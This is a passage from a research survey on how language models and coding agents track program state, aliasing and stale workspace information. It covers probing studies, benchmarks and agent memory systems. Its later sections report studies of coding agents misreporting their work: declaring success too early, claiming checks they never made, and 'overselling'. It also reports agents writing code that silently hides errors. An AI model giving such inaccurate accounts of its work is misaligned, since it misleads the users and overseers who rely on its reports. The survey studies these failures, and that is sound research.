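In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand why a program takes one path and not another. They asked 13 models which lines a program would execute on a given input, and how to change the input to reach a branch it missed. Models that did well on one task often failed when they had to get both right.

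Weaker models often depend on familiar names and symbols, while the best can follow unfamiliar rules through a short program.

### Shared objects in these tests

None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing, and neither does StateBench, but some of the tests here at least use programs in which sharing can occur:

| Test | Values that models predict | Shared mutable objects |
|---|---|---|
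| Altered language rules | Whole numbers in named variables | None |
| Rahmani's long sequences | Numbers reassigned among five variables | None |
| Checkpoint states | Selected variables in contest programs and algorithms | Possible, but not scored separately |
| CRUXEval and *CoRE* | Outputs of short functions, and in *CoRE* also values along the way | Possible, but not scored separately |
| Altered library tests | Values that unit tests check | Likely, but not scored separately |
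| SWE-FLUX | Variables, object fields and containers in real repositories | Likely, but not scored separately |

SWE-FLUX, the benchmark by Taherkhani and colleagues, comes closest to the code that agents work on. It has 480 questions about test runs in 12 Python repositories, and the best of five models answered 37.7% correctly. On data flow, the top score was 6%. Those questions can require a model to list every link between an assignment and a later use among ten variables, so part of the difficulty is producing a complete list. Still, the researchers read the best model's 299 wrong answers and judged that 93% came from misunderstanding the program, not from formatting errors or small numerical slips.

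The format of the Code World Model's traces raises a further problem for sharing. Three lines of Python show it:

```python
a = []
b = a          # alternative: b = []
b.append(1)
```

With either version of line 2, a record of the variables' values just before the last line shows two empty lists, but the last line changes `a` in only one version. The model therefore can't predict the next state from the recorded one alone and has to look back at line 2. The traces also omit global variables, so they don't show when a function changes a list that only a global variable refers to. A model could still learn how references work from the source code that accompanies each trace. But Rahmani's 90% accuracy over 128 steps came from programs that only reassign numbers, where a model needs to know only the values.

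## Studies of how models represent variables internally

Researchers can't tell from a correct answer whether a model updated every variable line by line or traced only the one it needed, so they examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as a variable's current value, from the activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they replace some activations with those from a run on a different input and check whether the output changes as expected.

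Both methods usually target the residual stream, which consists of one vector per token that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Attention heads copy information only from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. When a model processes a write on line 4, it therefore can't change what it stored for line 1.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to do one thing. Each program had 16 assignments, followed by a query about one variable. A shortened example is:

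```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The answer is 1, which takes three steps to find: `c` leads to `b`, `b` to `a`, and `a` to 1. The other lines are distractors. In training, the chains had one to four steps, and the model learned to follow them in three phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with some digit |
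| Shallow heuristics | 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | Favors digits on the first two lines |
| Systematic mechanism | 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Follows the chain |

The heuristics did so well because long chains tended to start near the top of a program. A model could therefore get more than half the answers right without following any reference.

To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and transplanted activations from the altered run. They found that the digit moves along the chain. In the example, it would move from the vector for `1` to the one for `a` on line 2, then `b` on line 5, and finally the query. They describe the residual stream as addressable memory because one part of each vector encodes a variable's name and another part encodes a digit. Swapping only the digit part had the predicted effect 92% of the time,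 and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

The trained network still uses the first-line heuristic. When the answer is on line 1, the network sends that digit almost directly to the output, and the chain-following mechanism overrides this heuristic when the answer is elsewhere. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy stayed high for answers on later lines but fell sharply for answers on line 1.

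The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps with high accuracy, provided the answer wasn't on the first two lines. This is less impressive if the programs had the usual 16 assignments, because a 13-step chain would then leave room for at most three wrong digits. The interventions don't fully explain the result. A 12-layer network can't follow 13 links at one per layer, and the researchers lost the signal partway along chains of only four links.

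The network's answers were nearly perfect, but it didn't seem to keep a full record of the program's state. Probes at the end of each line recovered at most 31% of the values assigned so far, and the complete state only 9% of the time.

### Boxes whose contents change

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, three models trained on ordinary text and code. The models read short descriptions of seven boxes, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". They then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

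The researchers tested whether a model updates a record of every box's contents as it reads or works out a box's contents only when asked about that box. They trained one set of probes to identify which box, if any, held each of 100 objects, and another to identify only whether each object was in the box being asked about. Both sets of probes used the vector at the last token before the answer.

For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for the full state on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%). The probes for the box in question reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). A third set of probes detected whether the text had mentioned an object, so the model had encoded the objects without organizing them by box.

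The probe gave worse results at the period that ends the last operation, before any question, than at the last token, which comes after the question. The poor results at the last token are therefore probably not explained by the model no longer needing the other boxes. A linear probe on a single vector could still miss information spread over many tokens, so the evidence is stronger against a compact summary than against any running record.

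The models also didn't appear to replay the operations in order once the question arrived, because the probes didn't find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* likewise found no step-by-step simulation in small transformers trained to track shuffled objects. Some of these transformers combined neighboring shuffles in pairs, as in the theoretical construction. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar pairwise process to find the exact order. This second group generally did worse on long sequences.

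*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) also found that probes on a box task read the initial contents much better (54% to 87%) than the current contents (0% to 29%). But when six models tracked a variable through Python programs and gave the wrong value, a probe often recovered the correct one. Models can therefore represent the current value of a variable they need, which is consistent with computing it on demand.

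### Removing an object by name

Tang and colleagues found that a "Remove" operation marks the object's name, which makes the model less likely to mention that object later, whichever box the question is about. When they erased this mark, the model listed the object again. Erasing a similar mark at the box number did not have this effect.

This shortcut works as long as every object is unique and stays removed. The researchers predicted that it would fail otherwise, and tested 300 examples of each of three kinds:

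| Situation | Correct answer includes | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits it | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | the peach | 62% | 1% |

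The pill example is the reverse of aliasing. Two objects share one name, and the model treats a change to one as a change to both.

### How a model looks something up

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could support such on-demand answers. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B and two other models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. When the model reads the name of a drink, it stores an address there that encodes which character and container the drink belongs to. A later question about that character and container produces a matching pointer, which attention uses to find the drink. The researchers compare this to dereferencing a pointer in a program.

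The look-up has two stages, and the first returns only the drink's place in the story. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a story where the answer was coffee, but replaced the first stage's result with the result from another story, where the answer was tea. The model answered "beer", the drink in the original story at the same place as tea in the other. This is good evidence that the model was passing along a reference, since copying the answer itself would have produced "tea".

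Language models' use of position to look things up becomes unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of linked items, such as people and the foods they love. In Gemma-2-2B, position largely determined the answer at either end of a list of 20 groups of three items. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of responses to an intervention, and many of the rest were nearby entries. The models compensated by also using the names themselves and direct pointers to the answer. None of the groups changed during a test, so the study doesn't show how these mechanisms handle updates.

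### Why aliases would be harder to look up

When Python appends "x" to the list that `a` and `b` share, it does the work once, and every later read through any name finds the new host. A model that looks values up on demand would have to reconstruct the change when it reaches `print(b)`:

1. Trace `b["hosts"]` back through the copy on line 3 to the list created on line 1.
2. Find the other expressions that refer to this list, including `a["hosts"]`.
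3. Find every change made through any of them, including the append on line 4.

The network that Wu and colleagues trained does something like the first step. The second step goes the other way, from an object to its other names, and none of these tasks requires it. A search for `b` alone would find line 3 but miss line 4. To read `defaults["hosts"]` later, the model would have to search again, because it would not have updated a shared record the first time.

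A model that looks up values on demand could still track a change made through another name. If it recognized on line 4 that `a["hosts"]` was the list from line 1, it could store the change under the list's identity instead of the name `a`, and a later look-up through `b` could find it. The removal experiments give reason to doubt that models do this reliably, because the mark in them was attached to a name. But those models were reading about boxes, and they might handle references in code differently.

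Workspace state raises a similar problem. If a file changes after its text enters the prompt, the model has to connect the outdated text with the later change each time it uses the file. Writing "`a` and `b` share this list" or "this file has changed" would state the connection in the text, where later look-ups could find it.

### Nested function calls

A model that has found the right information may still be unable to use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose answers were single digits. At each layer, they checked whether a probe could read the answer from the model's activation vector. They also moved that vector into a prompt that contained the question but no code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7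 layers before the remaining layers could produce it.

Deeper function calls made the second step much harder. As the depth rose from one call to three, the share of programs in which the answer became usable and the final output was correct fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. The layer at which the probe first found the answer hardly changed. With ten possible digits, a probe will sometimes be right by luck, but the main findings held when the researchers required it to be right at two or three layers in a row.

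For some failures across the six kinds of program tested, inserting the earlier vector near the end of the network produced the right answer in 22% to 38% of cases. Models may therefore struggle with layers of helper functions partly because they don't use the result in time, even when they have found it. Written reasoning would give the model more passes to use it, but these tests allowed only one.

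### From these models to current agents

Most of these experiments used small or older models that answered without written reasoning and could not run code. They show mechanisms that transformers can learn, but not how often current agents make the resulting mistakes. Some failures may disappear with scale, as the drop from 62% to 1% for reintroduced objects suggests, though the larger model still failed often on the other two tests. Outside researchers can't apply these methods to proprietary models because the methods require access to the models' activations.

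*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) came closer to current practice by probing two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, during 22,714 runs on real software tasks. The best probe for whether the current program passed its tests had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen passing case above a randomly chosen failing one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another probe detected whether the agent's edits had broken a test that passed at the start, with an AUC of up to 0.75 for Laguna.

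These results show that an agent's activations contain some information about side effects, but the probes may partly reflect the difficulty of the task or test results already in the agent's context. The probes also concern the program as a whole, so they don't show whether the activations encode which variable changed. Silva and colleagues did not test whether the agents used the information.

None of these studies examined two names for one mutable object, though such work may exist elsewhere. A direct test could compare programs that start with `a = []`, then run either `b = a` or `b = []`, then run `b.append(1)`, and are otherwise identical. If a model updates shared objects as it reads, a probe should find the new contents of `a` right after the append in the `b = a` version. If the model looks up the contents only when needed, the probe should find them only once the program or a question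 refers to `a` again.

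## Experiments with agents working in whole repositories

Poor execution prediction should matter less for agents that can run code than for models that only answer questions. How much less depends on what the agent runs, and when. Suppose a user asks an agent for a web page that shows people's profiles without their email addresses. The agent writes `public_view`, which calls an existing function:

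```python
def load_profile(user_id):
    return read_from_database(user_id)   # a new dictionary each time

def public_view(user_id):
    profile = load_profile(user_id)
    profile["email"] = "hidden"
    return profile
```

This works, because `public_view` changes a dictionary that nothing else uses. The user then complains that the page is slow, and the agent adds a cache:

```python
cache = {}

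def load_profile(user_id):
    if user_id not in cache:
        cache[user_id] = read_from_database(user_id)
    return cache[user_id]
```

Every call for the same user now returns the same dictionary. After anyone opens a user's public page, the code that sends receipts reads "hidden" instead of the address, even though the text of `public_view` hasn't changed.

A two-line script would expose the error by calling `public_view(7)` and then printing the email address from `load_profile(7)`. But the project's tests may start each function with an empty cache, so no test reads the shared dictionary twice. Running the whole program might take an hour or need a database that the agent can't reach. The agent may also have run this script before it added the cache, in which case its context holds a result that is no longer correct.

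### Rewriting a repository without changing what it does

Rewriting a single function can change how well a model predicts its output. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting code also changes how well agents fix bugs in whole repositories. They took 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, and built eight agents by combining two harnesses with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent attempted every issue 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten versions, a total of 17,280 runs. Repeated attempts are important because an agent can solve an issue on one attempt and fail on the next.

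A program produced each version by choosing three of 14 rewrites at random. It applied them to 70% of the places where they fitted, in every file that the known fix changes and in a random selection of other files. Some rewrites resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement, while others insert code that never runs. The researchers tried each rewrite throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed.

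The success rate fell in 13 of 16 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and benchmark. The fall was statistically significant in six, where chance alone would produce about one. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 in the mini-SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. With the same model and harness, the success rate fell by only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. No model was consistently more robust than the others.

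None of the 14 rewrites adds an alias or a layer of project code between a caller and the data. The closest is a rewrite of `for` loops that introduces Python's built-in functions `iter` and `next`. The study therefore measures how much agents' scores drop when code merely looks different, not the effect of indirection. Deliberately picking the most damaging versions could lower scores further than random selection did. The study still gives a useful baseline, because a rewrite that adds aliases would have to lower scores by clearly more than a few points before anyone could attribute the drop to the aliases.

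Such a rewrite might put `hosts = config["hosts"]` near the top of a function and change a later `config["hosts"].append(h)` to `hosts.append(h)`. Automating this is harder than swapping branches, because the tool has to check that nothing replaces `config["hosts"]` between the two lines, which itself requires tracking aliases.

Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 of the runs closely. In one, an agent using Kimi K2.5 saw a unit test fail in code where a rewrite had split a log message into pieces. It blamed the split message rather than its own edit and submitted an incorrect patch. It had run the right test and had an up-to-date result, but it drew the wrong conclusion.

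*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the average success rate of agents looking for a known flaw fell from 32.8% to 19.1% after ordinary refactoring.

### Failures after reaching the right code

Better state tracking would do little for agents if they failed mainly because they couldn't find the relevant code. To find out whether this was the case, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared 16,758 agent runs from seven models in three harnesses with the known fix for each issue. They counted a failed run as having edited the right code if it changed at least half of the functions that the known fix changes.

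In two of the harnesses, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, 60% to 69% of the five more capable models' failures on SWE-bench Verified met this standard. These models included GPT-5 and several versions of Qwen3. On PolyBench Verified, which includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, only 21% to 33% of the same models' failures in SWE-Agent met the standard. In most of the rest, the agent hadn't opened the right files or read the right functions.

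Kim and colleagues then classified the 914 SWE-Agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which an agent had edited the right code. The largest group, 39.7%, is what they call coherence collapse, where the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. This amounts to 22.6% of all SWE-Agent failures on that benchmark. It combines two patterns:

- In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, and none of those edits survived in the final patch.
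- In 97 runs, an intermediate edit had more than half its tokens in common with the known fix, and a later edit overwrote or corrupted it.

The first pattern is hard to interpret, since an agent that throws away three bad attempts may be debugging sensibly. The second is more suggestive, though a patch can share most of its tokens with a correct one and still be wrong. The clearest evidence is five runs in which the agent wrote a patch identical to the known fix and later undid it. All five patches passed the full test suite when the researchers submitted them.

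These five runs are only 0.3% of the failures, but they show that an agent can have a correct program in its workspace without identifying it as correct. A harness could prevent such losses by saving a checkpoint after each successful test run, provided the agent has a test that detects the fix.

Agents overwrote nearly correct edits no more often in long runs than in short ones, so a filling context window probably doesn't explain the overwriting. The first pattern did become more common in longer runs. The classification records how the patch's text changed, but not why. An agent might overwrite a good fix because it wrongly predicts a side effect, trusts an old test failure, or misunderstands the issue.

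### Long series of changes

Most benchmarks stop after one task, but in a real project an agent has to build on its earlier changes. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a web server and then modified it in response to up to 100 successive requests. Each request contained five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a relationship between two kinds of record. A run ended at the first request the agent failed. The researchers tested seven open-weight models in six harnesses, on 20 series of requests.

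Without feedback from the tests, the best combination averaged 6.2 successful turns, counting the initial server as the first. In the OpenCode harness, the model GLM-5 averaged 4.5 turns without feedback and 57.0 when it could see exactly which checks had failed and retry twice. When it had the same two retries but learned only that something had failed, it averaged 10.7. Most of the gain therefore came from the details of the failures rather than the extra attempts.

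These averages don't show that agents lose track as a project grows, because a constant success rate could produce the same averages. An agent with a constant 82% chance of handling each turn correctly would average about 4.5 turns before its first failure, and one with a constant chance of just under 99% would average 57 of the possible 101.

The recorded causes of failure also point to problems other than state tracking under indirection. Agents often broke written rules, for example by accepting an empty value in a field that didn't allow one. Some failures did involve references between records, such as deleting a record without deleting others that depended on it. When agents had up to ten retries, harness faults became more prominent. Several agents tried to stop their test server with a command so broad that it shut down their own harness.

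*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) divides 36 programming problems into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous stage, but no tests and no record of the earlier conversation. None of the 15 models completed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the stages.

That score is low partly because each stage repeats all earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When the researchers ignored the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. Newer models haven't clearly done better. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 9.7% of the stages and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 8.2%, though its setup may have differed.

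Agents in SlopCodeBench begin each stage without the earlier conversation, so tool outputs from previous stages can't mislead them. They have to work out the program's behavior from the code. That makes the benchmark more promising for studying how agents lose track of program state, but without tests, agents also have to guess at details that the specification only implies.

Code quality also declined. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that already had many branches, because agents tended to patch new logic into existing functions instead of writing separate ones. This is roughly the opposite of adding layers of calls, so extra helper functions are not an obvious explanation for the failures, though a long function can still be hard to follow.

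The idea that agents need an explicit record of state predates these benchmarks. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 100 tasks that required coordinated edits to several files. An agent using GPT-4 completed 22% of them from the standard instructions (18% elsewhere in the paper), while a human developer with five minutes per task completed 87%. The researchers then gave the agent a summary of its previous edits before each step. This raised the number of completed tasks by 43.9% in relative terms, averaged over three sets of instructions.

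The harness in that experiment showed the model only its five most recent observations, so the summary restored information that the harness had removed. The gain shows that agents need to know what they have already changed, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can work this out from a complete history. Models have also improved so much since then that the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

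### Results that are no longer true

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested directly what an out-of-date result can do. For each of 27 short Python functions, they saved one wrong version and one correct version. They gave a model the correct version along with a report of failed tests and asked it to revise the code if necessary. In the key condition, the report came from the wrong version but claimed to describe the current one. With five attempts per function, each condition had 135 trials. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024:

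| Information given with the correct function | Trials in which the model broke it |
|---|---|
| Test report on the current code | 4 |
| Only whether the current code passed | 4 |
| No test information | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the old report | 17 |
| Test report on the earlier, wrong version | 34 |

One of the functions encodes text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. The wrong version had shifted them by 12. When an even smaller model received the old report, it changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

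The difference between 34 and 4 is statistically significant, but the difference between 34 and 17 is not. Some of the damage may therefore come from asking a model to revise correct code while giving it a page of irrelevant text. The old report was also mislabeled, whereas an agent's context normally shows that an edit came after a test. To notice the mistake, the model would have had to predict the current code's execution and see that it could not have produced those failures. An agent could have run the tests again instead.

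Gao and colleagues also tested current and outdated reports with agents working on 24 bugs in real repositories. The agents finished at most 12 tasks in any set of 288 runs, too few for the trials to have revealed an effect. The evidence that outdated reports cause errors therefore comes from small models and single functions.

Old information is common in longer runs. Yu and colleagues examined 403 moments at which Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was about to edit a repository. They judged that 73.4% of the tokens from its earlier observations were unnecessary for the rest of the task. Stale text accounted for most of these, or about 53% of all the observation tokens. The agent had made the edits itself, so its context usually also contained what it needed to correct the stale text.

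Indirection makes stale information harder to recognize. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent reads the function `read_config`, which calls `load`. It then changes an import so that `load` refers to a function for a different file format. The text of `read_config` has not changed, but what the agent learned about its behavior is no longer true. StateTape detects this by keeping a call graph and flagging any function whose calls now reach different code.

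Even that graph would not flag `public_view` in the profile example. The function's text is unchanged and it still calls `load_profile`, but its dictionary is now shared, and a call graph contains no information about aliases.

### Checking old evidence before using it

*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that treats every observation as a statement about one version of the repository. When an agent finishes a piece of work, such as an edit or a test run, the system stores the evidence in a permanent record, along with the files, functions and tests involved and the state of the repository at that moment. Links between records show which ones depend on, verify, correct or replace others.

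When the context window fills up, the system moves the full records out of the prompt and leaves short references to them. Before it brings a record back, it checks two conditions:

1. The parts of the repository that the evidence depends on still match the record.
2. No later record has replaced this one.

If either condition fails, or the system can't verify the first, the agent has to read the file or run the test again. A test result can be reused only if the tested function, the test and the test's recorded dependencies are all unchanged. In the profile example, adding the cache would stop the agent from automatically reusing its old script result if the record listed `load_profile` as a dependency.

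In one set of runs, 57.0% of the 9,226 stored records had at least one associated file that the agent later changed. The share of evidence that became false may be smaller, since an edit to one function can leave the rest of a file unchanged.

Xu and colleagues tested the system with one model, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, on several benchmarks. In the Codex harness, the percentages of tasks solved on two of them were:

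| Memory system | SWE-EVO (46 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's own | 47.8 | 35.4 |
| Stored records with a simple search | 65.2 | 32.1 |
| Stored records with links between them | 69.6 | 44.2 |
| Full MemTrace, which also maps the repository's structure | 69.6 | 56.6 |

The gain on DeepSWE is large, but on SWE-EVO, simply hiding old tool outputs reached 65.2%, solving two fewer tasks than the full system. None of these versions removes only the check for outdated evidence, so the benefit could come mostly from finding useful records more easily. StateTape improved the success rate of all six agents tested, by an average of 2.7 to 4.9 points depending on the benchmark, but it also fetched code that the agents had not yet read, which could likewise explain most of its gain.

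A simpler approach is to keep a log of what the agent has read, changed and run. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes such a log, which a harness can update without calling a model. It distinguishes rerunning a test after an edit, which may reveal something new, from rerunning it when nothing has changed.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose an agent submits the profile page with the cache, and customers' receipts go to "hidden". Several quite different runs could have produced that patch:

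| What happened during the run | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent reread both functions after adding the cache and assumed that each call still returned a new dictionary | It lost track of program state |
| The agent relied on the script result from before it added the cache | It lost track of workspace state |
| The agent never considered that other code might need the email address | It overlooked a requirement |
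| The agent ran the script, saw "hidden" and took it for the intended result | It misread correct evidence |

All four cases produce the same final code and the same test results, so success rates alone can't distinguish them on any of the benchmarks. Logs help by showing which commands an agent ran and when, but an agent doesn't always write down what it relied on. Giving agents better memory systems doesn't distinguish the cases either, because these systems change what an agent can find as well as removing outdated information.

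A more decisive experiment would vary the two kinds of state separately. `load_profile` would return a shared dictionary in one version of a repository and a copy in a matched version. In half of the runs on each version, the harness would rerun the agent's earlier commands after every edit and replace the old outputs. If sharing caused extra errors only when old outputs remained, workspace state would be the likely problem. If it caused as many extra errors when every output was current, the agents would be failing to follow the program or to choose a test that reveals the error. Errors that were equally common in all four conditions would have some other cause.

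The experiment would need many matched pairs, because Mahmud and colleagues calculated that with 20 runs per condition, a difference on a single issue must be at least about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

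## Records of agents in everyday use

Controlled experiments can separate the causes of an agent's mistakes, but they don't show how often those mistakes happen in ordinary work. Bug reports, session logs and merged code changes come from that work, but they usually show an error only if somebody noticed it, and even then they seldom include the cause.

### Bug reports about agent tools

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of problems that users of agent software report. It began with 32,373 issues, which are posts about bugs and requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, from four projects: Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, which are agents that people run directly, and LangChain and CrewAI, which are toolkits for building agents. Automatic filtering left 3,037 reports. Two researchers read these and kept 255 in which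 the problem depended on both a particular model response and how the harness handled it.

| Symptom | Reports | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | A fluent answer or a plausible change that is wrong |
| Crash | 71 | A session that ends or can't continue |
| Error in the output | 34 | An error message where the answer should be |
| Retry loop | 33 | The same action over and over |
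| Hang | 9 | No visible progress |

These faults occur at the boundary between model and harness, not in the code that agents write. In one Codex report, the agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness shortened the conversation to save space. The shortened version left out the edits, and the agent then behaved as if it had just started, drew up a new plan and waited for the user. Nothing crashed, so the user could discover the problem only by comparing the conversation with the files.

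In that case the agent lost track of workspace state, but few of the reports clearly describe this kind of failure. Chen and colleagues also sorted the reports by what the model did to trigger the problem. In half of the silent errors (54), the model ignored instructions. In 19 it produced output in a format the harness did not expect, and in 18 it made false statements, such as claiming to have tested a website with tools the agent couldn't use. Only 4, including the Java case, belong to the category for overlong contexts.

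The larger categories may include other state errors. One user complained that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file. The study counts this as an ignored instruction, but an agent working from an old copy of the file could do the same damage. The user suggested that the harness check a file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the model itself had to improve.

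A Gemini-CLI report shows how a tool can make such a mismatch visible. The agent tried to replace a passage that did not exactly match the file's text, and the editing tool rejected the edit. The agent reread the file and repeated the mistake until it reached a limit, which wasted time but did not corrupt the file.

In 116 of the 255 reports, developers joined the discussion but did not settle whether to change the harness or the model, and in another 38 they did not respond. The sample favors reports that attracted discussion, and users can report a silent error only after noticing it, so the table probably understates how common silent errors are relative to crashes.

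### Shared state in applications built with agents

In January 2026, DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published a list of nine failure patterns in code written by AI agents. Its researchers used five coding agents and app-building tools to create more than 15 applications step by step. They documented everything that went wrong, from small display faults to crashes, and sorted hundreds of failures into the nine patterns.

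The agents often failed to manage state that several components shared, particularly when they reorganized code, and sometimes did not work out what state an application needed to keep. For example, when a user drags the first task in a to-do list below the third, the agent's code updates part of the state but not the full order, so the tasks end up in the wrong order.

This is the closest example to aliasing in the published list, but the wrong order could have several causes. Two components might each keep their own copy of the tasks, both might change one shared task list, or the code that computes the new order might contain an ordinary mistake. The published list doesn't show which of these happened, and it gives no counts for the patterns. The researchers also built the applications themselves, with tools available in November 2025, so these failures are not a sample of other people's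 work.

The list is more informative about why errors stay silent. DAPLab found that agents repeatedly wrote code that suppressed errors to keep an application running. In a journal app, an agent used a placeholder instead of a real key for an outside AI service. The call failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day in place of a summary of the user's entry. Code like this can also hide state errors that would otherwise raise an exception.

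### What developers object to

Session logs record what an agent did and how the developer reacted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most came from developers who had saved their conversations in public repositories. The rest came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of about 6,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs.

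The researchers had GPT-5.4 find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, the same model discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, usually by declaring success too early. Only ignored constraints (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of everything agents reported. The roughly 3,640 false reports affected at most 18% of the sessions.

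The share of complaints that were about false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became less frequent per user message. However, the rise was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions. False reports make up a larger share of complaints in command-line sessions, so the overall rise may partly reflect a shift towards those sessions.

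The causes are much less certain than the symptoms. For false reports, 48.17% of the cause labels are "cannot determine". The experts agreed with each other on only 65% of the causes in a test sample, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer on 72%. Context loss, where the agent failed to carry earlier information forward, accounted for only 4.30% of all episodes, but no category covers a wrong belief about the current state of a program or workspace.

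In one episode, a build failed because of warnings in several source files, and the agent answered that those files did not exist in the current project. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files. The agent seems to have had a false picture of the workspace, but the episode's labels, "wrong project diagnosis" and "cannot determine", do not record this.

### How many false reports could be sincere

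An agent can give a false report because it has lost track of state. In another episode that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent said it had verified that all ten items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the program failed because the database had no column for it. The log excerpt fits two explanations. The agent might have checked the code that defines the column but not the database the program was using, which would be a sincere mistake about workspace state, or it might have claimed a check that it never made.

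Researchers looked for overselling in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from their own organization's work. They defined overselling as making work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. Claude Opus 5 compared each agent's claims with the tool outputs in the transcript, using a written rubric that the researchers had refined on sample sessions. When Claude rated a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the rating and then decided whether it should stand.

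The judges found severe overselling, meaning cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, in 1.8% of the sessions. In one severe case, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user, and the agent recorded a specific decision for each. Each agent model had worked on a different, non-random subset of the sessions, so the results are not a reliable guide to which models oversell most.

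Under the rubric, the judge could not rate a case as severe if the agent seemed to believe its claim and had some basis for it, such as a misread test summary. The 1.8% therefore excludes most sincere mistakes about state. It also doesn't measure deliberate deception, because a report with no basis counted as flagrant even when the transcript did not show what the agent believed.

Taken together, the two studies don't narrow the number of sincere mistakes very much. If all the false reports with an undetermined cause in the larger study were mistakes about state, there would be about 1,750 of them, and more if the other causes hid some too. If none were, there might be hardly any. Unlike laboratory tests of cheating, session logs don't let researchers control what an agent knew, but the order of its tool calls would still help. A false claim that the tests pass could have at least four histories:

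- The agent never ran the tests. A mistake about state is then unlikely, unless the harness had shortened the conversation and the agent misjudged what it had already done.
- The agent ran the tests successfully and then changed the code. It may have relied on an outdated result.
- The tests failed after the last change. The agent either misread the output or misrepresented it.
- The agent ran only some of the tests after the last change, and those passed. It may have wrongly believed that the change couldn't affect the others.

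The second and fourth histories are the best candidates for state errors. Neither study reports how many of its cases fit each one.

### Bugs traced to merged changes

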